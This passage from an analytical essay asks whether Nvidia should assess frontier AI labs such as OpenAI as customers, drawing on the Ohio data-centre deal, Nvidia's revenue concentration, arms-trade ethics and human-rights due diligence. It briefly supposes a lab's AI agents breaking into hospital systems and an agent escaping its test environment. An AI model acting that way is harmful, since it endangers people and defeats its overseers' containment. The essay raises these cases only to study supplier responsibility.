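Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of equipment on the first 4.25 gigawatts could amount to about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. The lower figure is more than Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October 2026. The rent guarantee, however, is not an order for chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* mentions separate talks about financing up to $350 billion of chip purchases over the life of the project, though neither company had confirmed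 the talks in that report. Nvidia has so far published much more about the rent than about its terms for selling the chips.

### Other sellers and other terms

Oracle, a cloud company, has a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing. Asianet Newsable reported that this was more than half of Oracle's $523 billion in contracted future sales at the end of November 2025. In this arrangement, the chip makers sell to Oracle rather than to OpenAI.

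AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, reversed the direction of the investment. Under terms announced in October 2025, OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and receive warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages, as deployments and AMD's share price reach agreed targets. AMD therefore has to track how much equipment OpenAI has running, at least to work out how many shares it owes.

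A month later Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. In its results for that quarter, Nvidia described an initial gigawatt of its systems for Anthropic, which had not previously run its models on Nvidia's infrastructure. These terms date from November 2025, and the companies may have revised them since.

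By August 2026 Nvidia had publicised investments of nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, according to Fortune (2026). It may invest more sparingly in future. Observer (2026) reports that in November Kress, as interim chief executive, told investors the company was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees."

### Why the biggest customers may not be the users

Contracts with labs are hard to find in Nvidia's accounts. Revenue for the quarter to October 2026 rose 103 per cent from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. Sales to the hyperscale companies grew by 71 per cent, and sales to the class that includes AI clouds, manufacturers and other businesses grew by 195 per cent. Libnanews (2026) warns against crediting all of the 195 per cent increase to the specialist clouds, since Nvidia does not break that class down further.

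Three direct customers accounted for 14, 11 and 11 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, or roughly $16 billion, $13 billion and $13 billion. Nvidia does not name them, and they may not be the three largest users of its chips. A direct customer can be a cloud company that runs the machines itself or a server builder with several customers of its own.

TechSpot's *Nearly 40% of Nvidia's revenue tied to two mystery customers, filing shows* reports that two direct customers brought in 23 and 16 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in an earlier quarter, the three months to July 2025. Two indirect customers, who bought mainly through those two, each accounted for more than 10 per cent. These shares overlap because the same revenue is counted once for the company that bought the chips from Nvidia and again for the company that bought the finished systems. Nvidia also said that an unnamed AI research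 company contributed a "meaningful" amount of revenue through both direct and indirect purchases.

A lab could therefore be Nvidia's largest user without appearing among its largest direct customers. Suppose each of the three companies in the October quarter had made half its purchases on behalf of the same lab. That lab would account for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, more than any of the three. Readers of the list would not know about the lab, though Nvidia's sales staff presumably would.

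### What the negotiation tells the seller

A product-level assessment suits sales that are anonymous, small, alike and soon over. The Ohio arrangement fits none of that description.

In a negotiated contract, the seller knows who the buyer is. Perera (2026), who reviewed the exhibits that SB Energy filed with American regulators, identifies the tenant of the first building as Vela I Holdings. A check on that name alone might turn up very little, but Vela is an OpenAI affiliate and another OpenAI company guarantees its lease. Nvidia therefore knows the user, the address, the power supply and roughly when the machines will start. It can also draw on whatever OpenAI has published about its plans and whatever former employees have said about them. In the notation used earlier, K is no longer empty, so P(H) is no longer the best available forecast. It is less clear what OpenAI will do in the buildings.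 In the announcement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of people using AI to find new medicines and start businesses, which describes what OpenAI's customers might do but not what OpenAI will train.

Most buyers are too small to change a product's use profile, but OpenAI is not. If the first generation of equipment in Ohio arrived evenly over three years, it would bring Nvidia $50 billion to $67 billion a year, or 11 to 14 per cent of its revenue at the October quarter's rate. OpenAI's conduct would then noticeably affect the average across buyers, so that average could not serve as independent reassurance about OpenAI. The size of the order also limits what OpenAI can attempt, since a lab with a thousand chips cannot run an experiment that needs a million. Courts sometimes treat a large volume as a sign of unlawful purpose, but only when it exceeds any lawful need, and a frontier lab's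 lawful need for chips is enormous.

Joint design removes the assumption that the seller finishes the product before meeting the buyer. In February 2026 Sachin Katti, who leads OpenAI's computing infrastructure, wrote of Nvidia, "This is not a vendor relationship. It is deep, ongoing co-design." He was trying to calm investors, so he had a reason to make the relationship sound close. But engineers who adapt a system to a customer's work have to know something about that work, such as how many chips must run one job together and how quickly they must exchange data. Katti also said that OpenAI was making Nvidia the core of both its training and its inference, so Nvidia could not plausibly claim afterwards to have thought the chips were only for answering customers' questions.

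However, co-design is weaker evidence of tailoring than it sounds. Nvidia's Rubin systems also run at Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and a feature that OpenAI asked for may suit all of them. By contrast, the surveillance system in the allegations against Cisco would have been of little use to anyone but a police state. Working with OpenAI's engineers mostly gives Nvidia information about how OpenAI uses Nvidia's machines, which it would have even if every customer received the same chip.

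A shopkeeper is paid before the customer uses the goods and may never think about them again, but a guarantor has to care what happens next. As guarantor of OpenAI's rent, Nvidia loses money if OpenAI cannot pay, so it has good reason to study OpenAI's business as a bank would, including what OpenAI intends to build and sell. Perera reports that if the tenant of the first building misses a payment, the landlord must send Nvidia a copy of the default notice. Nvidia may then pay the rent itself to keep the lease in force, though it has no duty to do so at that stage. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI, so it gains when OpenAI succeeds. Courts look for roughly this kind of stake when a venture is unlawful.

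Financing also gave Nvidia something to bargain with. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* points out that the guarantee closes the largest campus in OpenAI's plans to AMD and Broadcom. A supplier that can get a 20-year promise about whose chips go into a building could at least ask for a promise about how the tenant will use them. The conditions Nvidia has described protect its sales and its money, and none concerns how OpenAI tests its models. Customers such as Google and Microsoft would be harder to press because they design their own AI chips and do not need anyone to guarantee their rent.

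Financial backing makes the seller dependent on the customer too. If Nvidia stopped supplying a lab whose rent it had guaranteed, the lab might be unable to pay, and Nvidia could have to cover part of the shortfall. Huang said in October that he would cut off an irresponsible developer. Cutting off OpenAI would cost Nvidia less before the first building opens in 2028 than after all nine have opened. The exclusivity clause would make a refusal more effective, because OpenAI could not fill the empty racks with AMD's chips unless an exception applied.

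The garden shopkeeper decides within a minute whether to sell ten bags of fertiliser, using only what he knows at the counter. Nvidia expects to replace the equipment in Ohio several times during the 20-year leases, so it will have to decide whether to sell repeatedly, each time with several more years of OpenAI's record to consult. But a long contract is also harder to assess at the start, because nobody at either company can know in 2026 what OpenAI will be training in 2040 or who will be running it. If the seller doesn't keep updating K, it will end up relying on an outdated description of the customer.

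The last assumption, that a sale to one buyer takes nothing away from the others, fails when chips are scarce. In its July report, Nvidia said it was facing some supply constraints. If buyers want 150,000 chips and only 100,000 exist, some orders have to wait. The seller can choose which ones by a neutral rule, such as the date of the order or whether the customer's building is ready, so rationing does not force it to judge anyone's plans. But the seller is already comparing customers, and it can move a worrying one to the back of the queue without formally refusing to sell. This power may not last, because chips may be easier to get by the time the Ohio campus needs them. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia increased its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter.

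### Where the user is still out of sight

Nvidia can sign a big contract with several of these features and still learn little about the final use. In 2026 it began offering AI cloud companies a new kind of agreement, in which the cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia promises to rent computing from it, typically for six years. The cloud company may stop supplying Nvidia at any time and sell the capacity to other customers at a better price. Nvidia then receives part of that revenue if certain criteria are met. By July, Nvidia had promised $36 billion under such agreements.

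Nvidia can sign a large, long-term contract with a cloud company it knows, and have a financial interest in the outcome, without knowing who the company's tenants are. The tenants might be a language-model company one year and 300 small businesses the next. Nvidia can learn who they are if its contract gives it the right to ask, and the November export rule now requires it to find out whether large tenants come from restricted countries.

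Server builders can leave a similar gap. A builder may order parts in bulk before it knows which of its customers will take the finished machines, or it may be filling an order that a lab and Nvidia have already discussed in detail. The accounts look the same in both cases.

Even the Ohio campus could get a new tenant. Nvidia says that if OpenAI stopped using it, the "capacity can be resold to another qualified tenant", where "qualified" presumably means able to pay. It calls its computing "versatile" and "fungible", meaning that another customer could use the same machines. This is a good answer for an investor who wants to know whether the buildings would keep their value without OpenAI. It also means that a forecast about OpenAI would stop applying once it moved out, just as a study of xAI's plans would have been out of date once Anthropic had rented Colossus 1.

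In the meantime, though, the possibility of another tenant gives Nvidia no information about what OpenAI will do there. Nvidia would probably also have some warning of a change of tenant, at least if it followed a default, because the landlord has to send Nvidia a copy of the default notice.

### Four sales in order

How much a seller knows about the final use varies widely, even among sales of technically similar products. The table ranks four such sales from least to most knowledge. The third row assumes that Oracle buys Nvidia systems specifically to fulfil its contract with OpenAI.

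| Sale | What Nvidia can know about the final use | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A graphics card from a shop | What people generally do with such cards | The buyer's name, plans and later resale |
| Servers for an AI cloud with many tenants | The cloud company, the site and the number of chips | Most of the tenants, and who will replace them |
| Systems that Oracle installs for OpenAI | The lab, the approximate scale and whatever OpenAI's engineers have discussed with Nvidia | Oracle's terms with OpenAI, and whether it later moves the machines to other customers |
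| The Ohio campus | The lab, the buildings, the schedule, the financing and the kind of equipment | Which jobs the machines will run, and who will use them if OpenAI leaves |

The biggest change is between the second sale and the third, because the user becomes a particular company with a record and published plans. The difference between Oracle's systems and the Ohio campus is smaller and less certain. Nvidia has its own contractual rights in Ohio, while it has to get some of its information about the Oracle site from Oracle. But OpenAI's engineers may tell Nvidia just as much about either site. The second sale could move down the table if the cloud company turned out to have only one tenant.

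The ranking measures how much the seller knows, not how dangerous the buyer is. A stranger with a graphics card may be planning something awful, but he can do only so much with one card. Even in the last row, the seller's knowledge is incomplete. The campus could be used for training, inference or both, and the balance could change from week to week without a new delivery to alert Nvidia. Even OpenAI may not have decided yet how to divide machines that will not arrive until 2028.

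## Whether the harmless uses of GPUs matter in such a contract

When an interviewer asked Jensen Huang about an irresponsible developer, he pointed out that Nvidia's technology is general-purpose. Suppose Nvidia is considering another contract on the scale of the Ohio campus, with a lab whose plans worry people. There is a short argument that the game players, hospitals and weather forecasters who also use GPUs give it no reason to sign:

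1. A seller should judge a sale by its best evidence of what that sale will lead to.
2. In a negotiated contract with a frontier lab, the seller has far better evidence than the market average.
3. Once the seller has that evidence, other buyers' uses add no information about this sale.
4. The harmless uses of GPUs are therefore no reason to make the sale.

The argument removes one reason to sell but gives no reason to refuse. The lab may be careful, well run and likely to find new medicines, in which case Nvidia should sell to it for those reasons. If the risk were 1 per cent per chip, the sale would be well within the 5 per cent limit from the earlier example, even if every other GPU were used to guide missiles.

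Even a buyer that raises concerns may do some good with what it buys. The philosopher James Christensen argues in *Arming the Outlaws* (2018) that an oppressive government may use imported weapons to fight off an aggressor, which can protect its citizens as well as its own power. A lab with a poor safety record might likewise use its chips to defend hospitals against hackers. That would count in favour of selling to the lab, but it concerns how the lab itself uses GPUs, not how the rest of the market does.

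### The same rule for every buyer

One objection is that a seller should treat buyers alike, even when it has evidence that distinguishes them. Nvidia says it shares out scarce chips in roughly this way. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder* (2026), a customer's place in the queue depends on when it ordered and whether its data centre is ready, and Nvidia does not raise its quoted price as the queue grows. SemiWiki's summary of Huang's April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that customers without a finished site may have to wait longer. In February 2024, Huang similarly told investors "We allocate fairly" (Fortune, 2024).

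There is some evidence that Nvidia keeps to the prices it has agreed. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has been absorbing higher component costs to honour existing orders, and that it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent in a single quarter as a result.

A rule like this lets a customer see why it is waiting and plan accordingly. An executive's judgement is much less predictable. Huang said in October that he would cut off an irresponsible developer, and in November he resigned. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the board's chairman then told investors the board did not intend to reinstate him. A lab signing a 20-year lease could reasonably want terms that don't depend on one executive's opinion of its safety.

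The objection is also about power. According to Fortune (2024), Nvidia's customers see each chip they receive as an advantage over rivals who went without. If they are right, a dominant supplier that picks its customers also helps pick the winners in AI. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and has said it would invest in Anthropic. If it refused a third lab on safety grounds, the refusal would help the labs in which it has invested, even if it were sincere. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Nvidia had acted for safety or for profit.

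Antitrust law deals with part of this problem. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a manufacturer's right to choose its customers as long as it was not trying to create or keep a monopoly. In *Lorain Journal Co. v. United States* (1951), the Court ruled against an Ohio newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. European law is stricter with dominant companies. In *United Brands* (1978), the European Court of Justice held that a dominant banana supplier could not cut off a Danish distributor that was a long-standing customer and whose orders were normal. The distributor had helped advertise a rival's bananas. A lab that Nvidia cut off in Europe might rely on that case, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept fear of unsafe AI as a justification for cutting it off.

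The law of common carriers goes further. Under the old common law, a coach or ferry that served the public had to take anyone who could pay, if it had room. Huang has said he wants Nvidia to be "the foundation of the industry", and someone who took that literally might want the company to have a similar duty. Nvidia has no such duty now, and even common carriers could turn some people away. In *Jencks v. Coleman* (1835), Justice Joseph Story told a jury that a steamboat's owners could refuse passengers who caused disturbances, had suspicious characters, or came aboard to interfere with the owners' business. The passenger was an agent for a stagecoach line that competed with the owners' partner, so the case also shows how easily a power to exclude troublemakers can serve a commercial purpose.

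These are good reasons to limit how a dominant supplier judges its customers, but they don't justify judging a lab by how gamers use GPUs. A uniform rule can still depend on the customer. For example, a supplier could announce that it will not sell to any developer that fails an independent safety audit, apply this rule to every lab and let labs appeal. That would be about as predictable as a queue, and it would take the decision away from people who profit from a rival's success.

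The queue is also less neutral than it sounds. A customer's place depends on whether its site is ready, and Nvidia helps some customers get their sites ready. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* quotes Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, as saying that many frontier labs and specialist cloud companies are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support. Nvidia solves that problem for OpenAI by guaranteeing its rent. Since Nvidia chose to support OpenAI on special terms, it can hardly claim that fairness prevents it from considering how OpenAI differs from other customers.

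The objection does justify changing the argument slightly, to say that a seller should use the best evidence it may fairly use. When Nvidia's engineers work on a design with a lab, they may learn secrets valuable to the lab's rivals, and the lab would be foolish to share them if Nvidia could use them for any purpose. Nvidia could still judge the lab by the size of its order, its published plans and its public record.

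### Knowing the customer but not the work

Another objection is that Nvidia knows a great deal about a lab but very little about whether its work is safe. Huang's remark that there is a limit to how far Nvidia judges other companies' use of its technology can be read as an admission that a chip company isn't competent to say which AI is dangerous. The objection is fair, since a cement supplier may likewise know the builder, the site and the tonnage without knowing whether the dam will hold.

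But the supplier should estimate the danger from how often dams of this kind fail, or how often this builder's dams do, rather than from the average use of cement, much of which goes into pavements and patios. Suppose Nvidia thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful, with a risk of 2 per cent a chip, or reckless, with a risk of 30 per cent. It should put the risk at 16 per cent. Whatever odds it gave the two, its estimate would fall between 2 and 30 per cent, above the 0.1 per cent that applied to ordinary buyers. The estimate will be rough, since frontier labs are few and have short histories. The market average may be more precise, but it mostly reflects activities different from the lab's.

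If Nvidia cannot recognise an unsafe lab, it cannot recognise a safe one either, and it should say so when people ask about its customers. Huang has instead said that developers can control AI and deploy it safely. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he has also suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyber risk also serves as a sales pitch. He may be partly right, because a lab that warns of its model's dangerous abilities is also advertising them. But anyone who says that a customer's warnings are exaggerated is already judging the customer's work.

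Nvidia could also ask outside researchers for help in judging a lab. The Straits Times reports that the company is giving British research into AI safety $250 million worth of time on advanced computers over five years. Academics at Oxford, University College London and elsewhere will use it to study safeguards and ways of controlling AI agents. A company that supports such research can find people who can judge a lab better than its own sales staff, though these researchers may disagree with one another.

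The same remark by Huang could instead be about authority, since he also said that Nvidia does not run other people's companies. A supplier can refuse to sell cement for a dam without managing the builder. But if nobody else sells cement, a refusal is close to a veto, which is a reason to make such decisions carefully and by published rules.

### When the machines change hands

A lab can move its chips from training to inference without buying anything, and Nvidia tells investors that another tenant could use the Ohio campus. This might seem to make the rest of the market relevant again, since the seller does have to consider everyone who may use the chips during their working life, not only the first user.

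Christensen argues in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* that a government arming rebels can bring its troops or jets home if the rebels start killing civilians, but cannot get back rifles, which the rebels will go on using. A chip that Nvidia has sold is more like the rifles, while computing time that a cloud company rents out is more like the jets. Chip makers therefore have more reason than cloud companies to consider who might later use what they sell.

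However, the next user of a lab's data centre is unlikely to be a typical GPU owner, such as a teenager who plays video games, because the campus draws as much power as several nuclear reactors. IT Masters Mag reports that specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius rent to model developers, businesses and other heavy users of computing. The obvious tenant for a building full of machines suited to very large training runs is another lab, as it was when Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 from xAI.

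If one in five of the risky buyer's 100,000 chips passed to ordinary users before doing any harm, the average risk across the sale would fall from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent. About three in four would have to pass to such users to bring it below 5 per cent. If the chips went to an equally risky lab instead, the risk would not fall at all, and if the first lab was careful, a transfer could easily increase it. To forecast any of this, Nvidia needs to know about the lab's finances, the building and the companies that might want the building, rather than how many people play games.

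### If Nvidia refused, would someone else sell?

A seller can accept all this and still say that refusing is pointless because the lab would get its chips from another company. This argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which a refused buyer could get the same good elsewhere. It does not depend on how anyone else uses GPUs, and it is probably the best defence left to a supplier that has given up the argument from harmless uses.

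In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover noticed that this excuse, if valid, would justify almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since someone else will always apply for the job. He also thought the excuse was hard to refute if one judges acts mainly by their consequences, as he was inclined to do.

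A company that provides 1 per cent of a lab's computing might offer a weaker excuse, that its contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch. A week later, feeling guilty, they come back and instead each take a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. This time no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, and he calls this the principle of divisibility.

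He does not apply the principle to elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who already has enough to win does not change the result. Chip sales could resemble either case. If more chips simply speed up a lab's dangerous work, a supplier with a 1 per cent share is like the bandit with his beans. If a dangerous experiment needs 100,000 chips and the lab already has 150,000, another thousand are like surplus votes. Kagan (2011) describes the general puzzle, in which enough people acting the same way cause a bad result, though no one person's act seems to make a difference. A supplier rarely knows how many chips an experiment will need, so it cannot be confident that its own are surplus.

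Glover does not think it helps to ask "What if everyone did that?" when another supplier really is waiting to make the sale. He relies on the American philosopher David Lyons's argument that a fair version of the question must include the relevant circumstances. The question then becomes what would happen if every supplier sold to dangerous labs whenever an equally good supplier would otherwise do so, and the answer is that it would make no difference.

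Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful work, whereas the rival who takes it might not have chosen useful work. The scientist's refusal may also make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover doubts that the scientist should take the job in order to do it badly, because someone who has to lie all day at work may find it hard to stop at home.

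Side effects can also build on one another, in what Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. A refusal to supply a lab could start a spiral among suppliers, if each company that held back made it easier for the next to do the same. It could also slow a spiral among labs. If labs see a rival's chips as their own loss, a lab has less reason to rush its own order when a competitor has to wait a year for chips.

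Glover admits that side effects will not always settle the matter. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have little influence on anyone and a strong need for the salary. But somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell could make an enormous difference by refusing to go along with others. Nvidia is much closer to Russell than to the unknown scientist. If it turned away a frontier lab for being unsafe, every government and other supplier would hear about it the same day.

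A seller might also refuse simply to avoid taking part. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover worried that people who follow the principle keep themselves blameless at other people's expense. He still admired them and thought that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Lundbeck and Pfizer can appeal to this principle without showing that they prevented any executions. It would give Nvidia only a weak reason to refuse a lab if a less careful supplier then took over the whole account.

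#### Christensen's replies

The argument from replaceability is common in the arms trade, and Christensen sets out a fairly strong version of it. If an oppressive regime is going to buy weapons from someone, it may be better for a liberal democracy to get the money and the influence than for Russia or China to get them. He replies on the argument's own terms, without assuming that helping a tyrant is wrong whatever the result:

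- An extra seller increases competition, so the regime pays less and can buy more.
- Some sellers have better weapons than others, so the replacement may not be as good.
- A country that sells to the regime cannot credibly persuade others to stop, or put economic pressure on them.

Christensen concedes that competition would also reduce what oppressive exporters earn, which weakens his point about price.

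That point needs adjusting for AI chips, because Nvidia says it does not change its quoted prices with demand. But a supplier can also make a purchase cheaper by financing it. Nvidia's guarantee presumably makes lenders and landlords more willing to deal with OpenAI. Few chip companies could take on a possible $105 billion in rent and power payments, so a company that could replace Nvidia's chips might still be unable to replace its guarantee.

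The point about quality is stronger. Kerravala argues that Nvidia's advantage comes less from its chips than from the systems, software and supply chain it has built around them. A lab that had to leave Nvidia would lose time rewriting software and learning to run unfamiliar machines. Still, Anthropic became a frontier lab before it ran its models on Nvidia's infrastructure, so a lab that prepares can evidently do without Nvidia.

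Christensen's point about persuading other sellers also applies to Nvidia, which could hardly urge AMD not to supply a customer while filling that customer's orders itself. A public statement or a request to the government would be safer than a private call to AMD, because an agreement between competitors not to supply a particular company can be an illegal boycott under antitrust law, even if they mean well.

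His argument against selling to a bad buyer in order to influence it is less convincing for chips. He argues that a government can offer a regime many other inducements, and that the tools of oppression are among the worst. A chip supplier has few other inducements to offer a lab, and it could make each delivery depend on safety testing. In principle, selling with conditions might do more good than refusing, though Nvidia has described no such condition in Ohio.

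Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* also distinguishes conditional sellers, who sell only if the sale is unlikely to make a difference, from unconditional sellers, who would sell anyway. Many sellers who say "someone else will do it" are probably unconditional, since they would not stop if their competitors went bankrupt. Such sellers use replaceability to excuse a decision they made for other reasons. To find out which kind Nvidia is, one could ask whether it would refuse a dangerous lab that had no other supplier. Huang's "yes" in October suggests that it would refuse, but nobody has tested this yet.

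Christensen also thinks that arms sales can wrong people by treating them as if they didn't matter, even when the sale changes nothing. Offers can do this too, and he points out that they add up. A regime that buys its rifles from one country will not buy the same rifles from another, but ten countries can all invite its generals to an arms fair, and each invitation separately insults its victims. This argument fits a supplier courting a police force that tortures people, but it fits a supplier courting a frontier lab rather badly. Such a lab takes risks with everyone's safety, including its own employees', so there is no particular group of victims for a sale to insult. The case against supplying it depends mostly on whether a refusal would reduce the danger.

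#### When everyone is short of chips

Every version of the excuse assumes that somebody else has chips to sell. In November 2026 Kress said that demand still exceeded supply. Nvidia's rivals need memory and manufacturing capacity that are also scarce, so they could not simply produce another 100,000 chips for a lab that Nvidia had refused. The lab would have to wait, persuade a rival to put it ahead of other customers, or rent machines from a cloud company that had already bought them.

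Renting is the easiest of these and the hardest for Nvidia to prevent. Megaspeed apparently got more Nvidia chips despite the company's ban, and a well-known lab with billions of dollars might have more success getting them. A refusal would therefore have little effect unless Nvidia's other customers also agreed not to supply the lab.

Replaceability would also increase over time. A refused lab's money could pay for a rival's new factory capacity, and the largest cloud companies are already designing chips of their own. When an analyst asked Kress whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against those chips, she avoided a direct answer, according to Tom's Hardware. A refusal that delayed a lab by a year might therefore delay it by only a few weeks if Nvidia tried the same thing in 2032. (Even a temporary delay could be useful if the lab or its regulators spent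 the time making the work safer.)

### Who gets the chips instead

The harmless uses of GPUs still matter to some of Nvidia's decisions, such as whether to make a product at all. The decision to make Feynman, the generation of chips that Nvidia plans for 2028 according to Kerravala, depends on what all the buyers are likely to do with the chips.

A defender of the contract might argue that the lab's orders help pay for developing the chips that hospitals will use. That could be true in a weak market, where the next generation might not be worth developing without the lab's money. Nvidia should then count the benefit to hospitals, but only to the extent that this sale helps them, regardless of how many already use GPUs. While other customers are waiting to buy everything Nvidia can make, losing one lab's orders is unlikely to leave it short of money for development.

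The profile can also help the seller decide where scarce chips should go. In the earlier example, the seller could expect 20,000 of the risky buyer's 100,000 chips to contribute to serious harm. If it sends those 100,000 chips to ordinary buyers instead, it can expect 100 to do so. With the invented figures of $1,000 of benefit per chip and $20,000 of damage per harmful chip, the benefit stays at $100 million while the damage falls from $400 million to $2 million.

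The improvement is smaller if the risky buyer finds chips elsewhere. Let r be the fraction of its order that it manages to replace, and suppose that it does so by taking chips that other suppliers would have sold to ordinary buyers. The expected number of harmful chips among the 100,000 is then

20,000 × r + 100 × (1 − r).

If the buyer replaces half its order, the result is 10,050. If it replaces nine-tenths, the result is 18,010, and if it replaces everything, refusing the sale achieves nothing. The formula assumes that half as many chips do half as much harm, but they may do less or more than that. A buyer whose experiment needs all 100,000 chips at once could not run it with 90,000, so even a small shortfall might prevent a disaster. Another buyer might run the same experiment on half the chips and take twice as long.

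Whether refusing a frontier lab makes anyone safer depends on who gets the chips instead. It will not help if they go to another frontier lab with the same risk, or to a cloud company that will rent them to the lab Nvidia has just refused. A game player cannot use a rack of data-centre equipment, so the harmless alternative would have to be something like a cloud company that serves banks and manufacturers. To get the benefit of refusing one customer, Nvidia would therefore have to assess the next one too, which it would not do by following a queue based on order dates and finished buildings.

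Harmless demand also affects sales that would otherwise be acceptable. Suppose the lab's risk were only 3 per cent a chip. Selling it 100,000 chips would bring $100 million of benefit and $60 million of damage, a net gain of $40 million. If Nvidia had chips to spare, it should make that sale and supply everyone else as well. In a shortage, the lab should wait, because the same chips would bring a net gain of $98 million if they went to ordinary buyers. But if the lab made much better use of its chips than other buyers, producing $2,000 of benefit a chip, its purchase would be worth $140 million after damage, and it should go first. A lab that expects to cure diseases can make this argument, but it needs evidence about its own work.

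When chips are scarce, harmless demand elsewhere makes it cheaper for Nvidia to refuse a lab, but it doesn't make selling to that lab any better. Nvidia could sell the chips to other buyers, so it would lose little apart from whatever it had to pay under guarantees it had already given. If supply caught up with demand, a refusal would cost Nvidia more, because it might be left with unsold chips, and would achieve less, because the lab could more easily buy from someone else.

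## Assessing a frontier lab as a customer

If Nvidia judged a lab by its conduct, it could use an existing standard, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 for companies of every size and industry. The Principles are not binding law and were not written with AI in mind. But a lab whose systems might kill people threatens the right to life, much as a leaking chemical plant does.

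### Three relations to harm

A company may cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a customer. A chip factory that poisons a river causes harm. A company that helps a customer do damage contributes to it. If the customer does the damage with the company's product but no further help, the company may only be linked to it.

Ruggie (2016), the political scientist who drafted the Principles, stressed in a letter that a company's responsibility depends on its relation to the harm. A company that causes harm must stop. One that contributes to harm must stop contributing, help repair the damage and use its influence to reduce any harm that remains. One that is only linked to harm has no duty to pay for repairs but should still try to prevent the harm. What it should do depends on its influence over the customer, how crucial the relationship is, how severe the abuse is,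 and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people.

Suppose a lab's AI agents break into a hospital's computers and patients die. Nvidia would not have caused the deaths, and if it had sold the lab ordinary chips and had no warning of danger, it would probably only be linked to them. In a 2017 comment on a paper by a group of banks, Ruggie said that whether a company contributed to a harm or is only linked to it depends on how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, what it knew or should have known, and how good its precautions were. Nvidia designs systems with OpenAI's engineers and has agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's rent, so it would find it harder to call itself a bystander to OpenAI's conduct than to the conduct of someone who bought a graphics card in a shop.

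The Principles define "leverage" as a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A company should use any leverage it has and, if it lacks leverage, try to gain some, for instance by offering incentives or working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship. Nvidia has plenty of leverage over a lab that is short of chips and needs a guarantor.

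Under the Principles, a company may take longer to leave a relationship that is crucial to it, such as one that provides an essential product or service with no reasonable alternative source. That example fits OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia better than Nvidia's dependence on OpenAI, because Nvidia mainly gets money from OpenAI, and other customers are waiting to buy. A company that stays must be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm.

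The Principles also recommend starting these checks early, since the terms of a contract can raise or lower the risk. They recommend considering harm to other people as well as the company's own losses, because a lab with excellent credit can still endanger the public.

### A questionnaire for surveillance equipment

In September 2020, the US State Department issued guidance that turned the Principles into something closer to a questionnaire for American companies selling products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills notes that the guidance is voluntary and also covers "unintended" capabilities, so it is relevant to makers of ordinary sensors or data software even if most of their customers use them innocently. Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020) sets out the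 guidance's eight steps, which the right-hand column below adapts to a frontier lab.

| Step for a surveillance sale | Equivalent question about a lab |
|---|---|
| Review how the product could be misused, and whether it is widely available | Could the lab run a dangerous experiment with these chips that it could not run without them? |
| Review the record of the particular agency that is buying | What has gone wrong at this lab, and what did it do afterwards? |
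| Review the laws that govern the buyer | Which laws make the lab disclose its tests and accidents? |
| Review everyone involved, including resellers | Who else will use the machines? |
| Adapt the product to make misuse less likely | Can the equipment isolate an AI agent that leaves its test environment? |
| Put safeguards in the contract before the sale | What must the lab report, and when may the supplier stop? |
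| Keep checking after the sale, and investigate complaints | Has anything changed since the last delivery? |
| Report publicly at least once a year | Will the supplier publish its criteria and how it applied them? |

As under the export rules, a red flag does not end the deal, but under the guidance the seller should also consider whether changing the product or contract would reduce the risk enough. Sellers should look at the specific agency where they can, not just its government. This distinction is close to the one between judging a lab and judging the AI industry.

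The comparison has limits. A police force that tracks journalists usually does so deliberately, and human rights law already condemns it, whereas a lab that loses control of an agent has had an accident, and experts disagree about how bad the next one might be. So a supplier could complete every row of the table and still not know how to weigh the answers.

### What a supplier could find out

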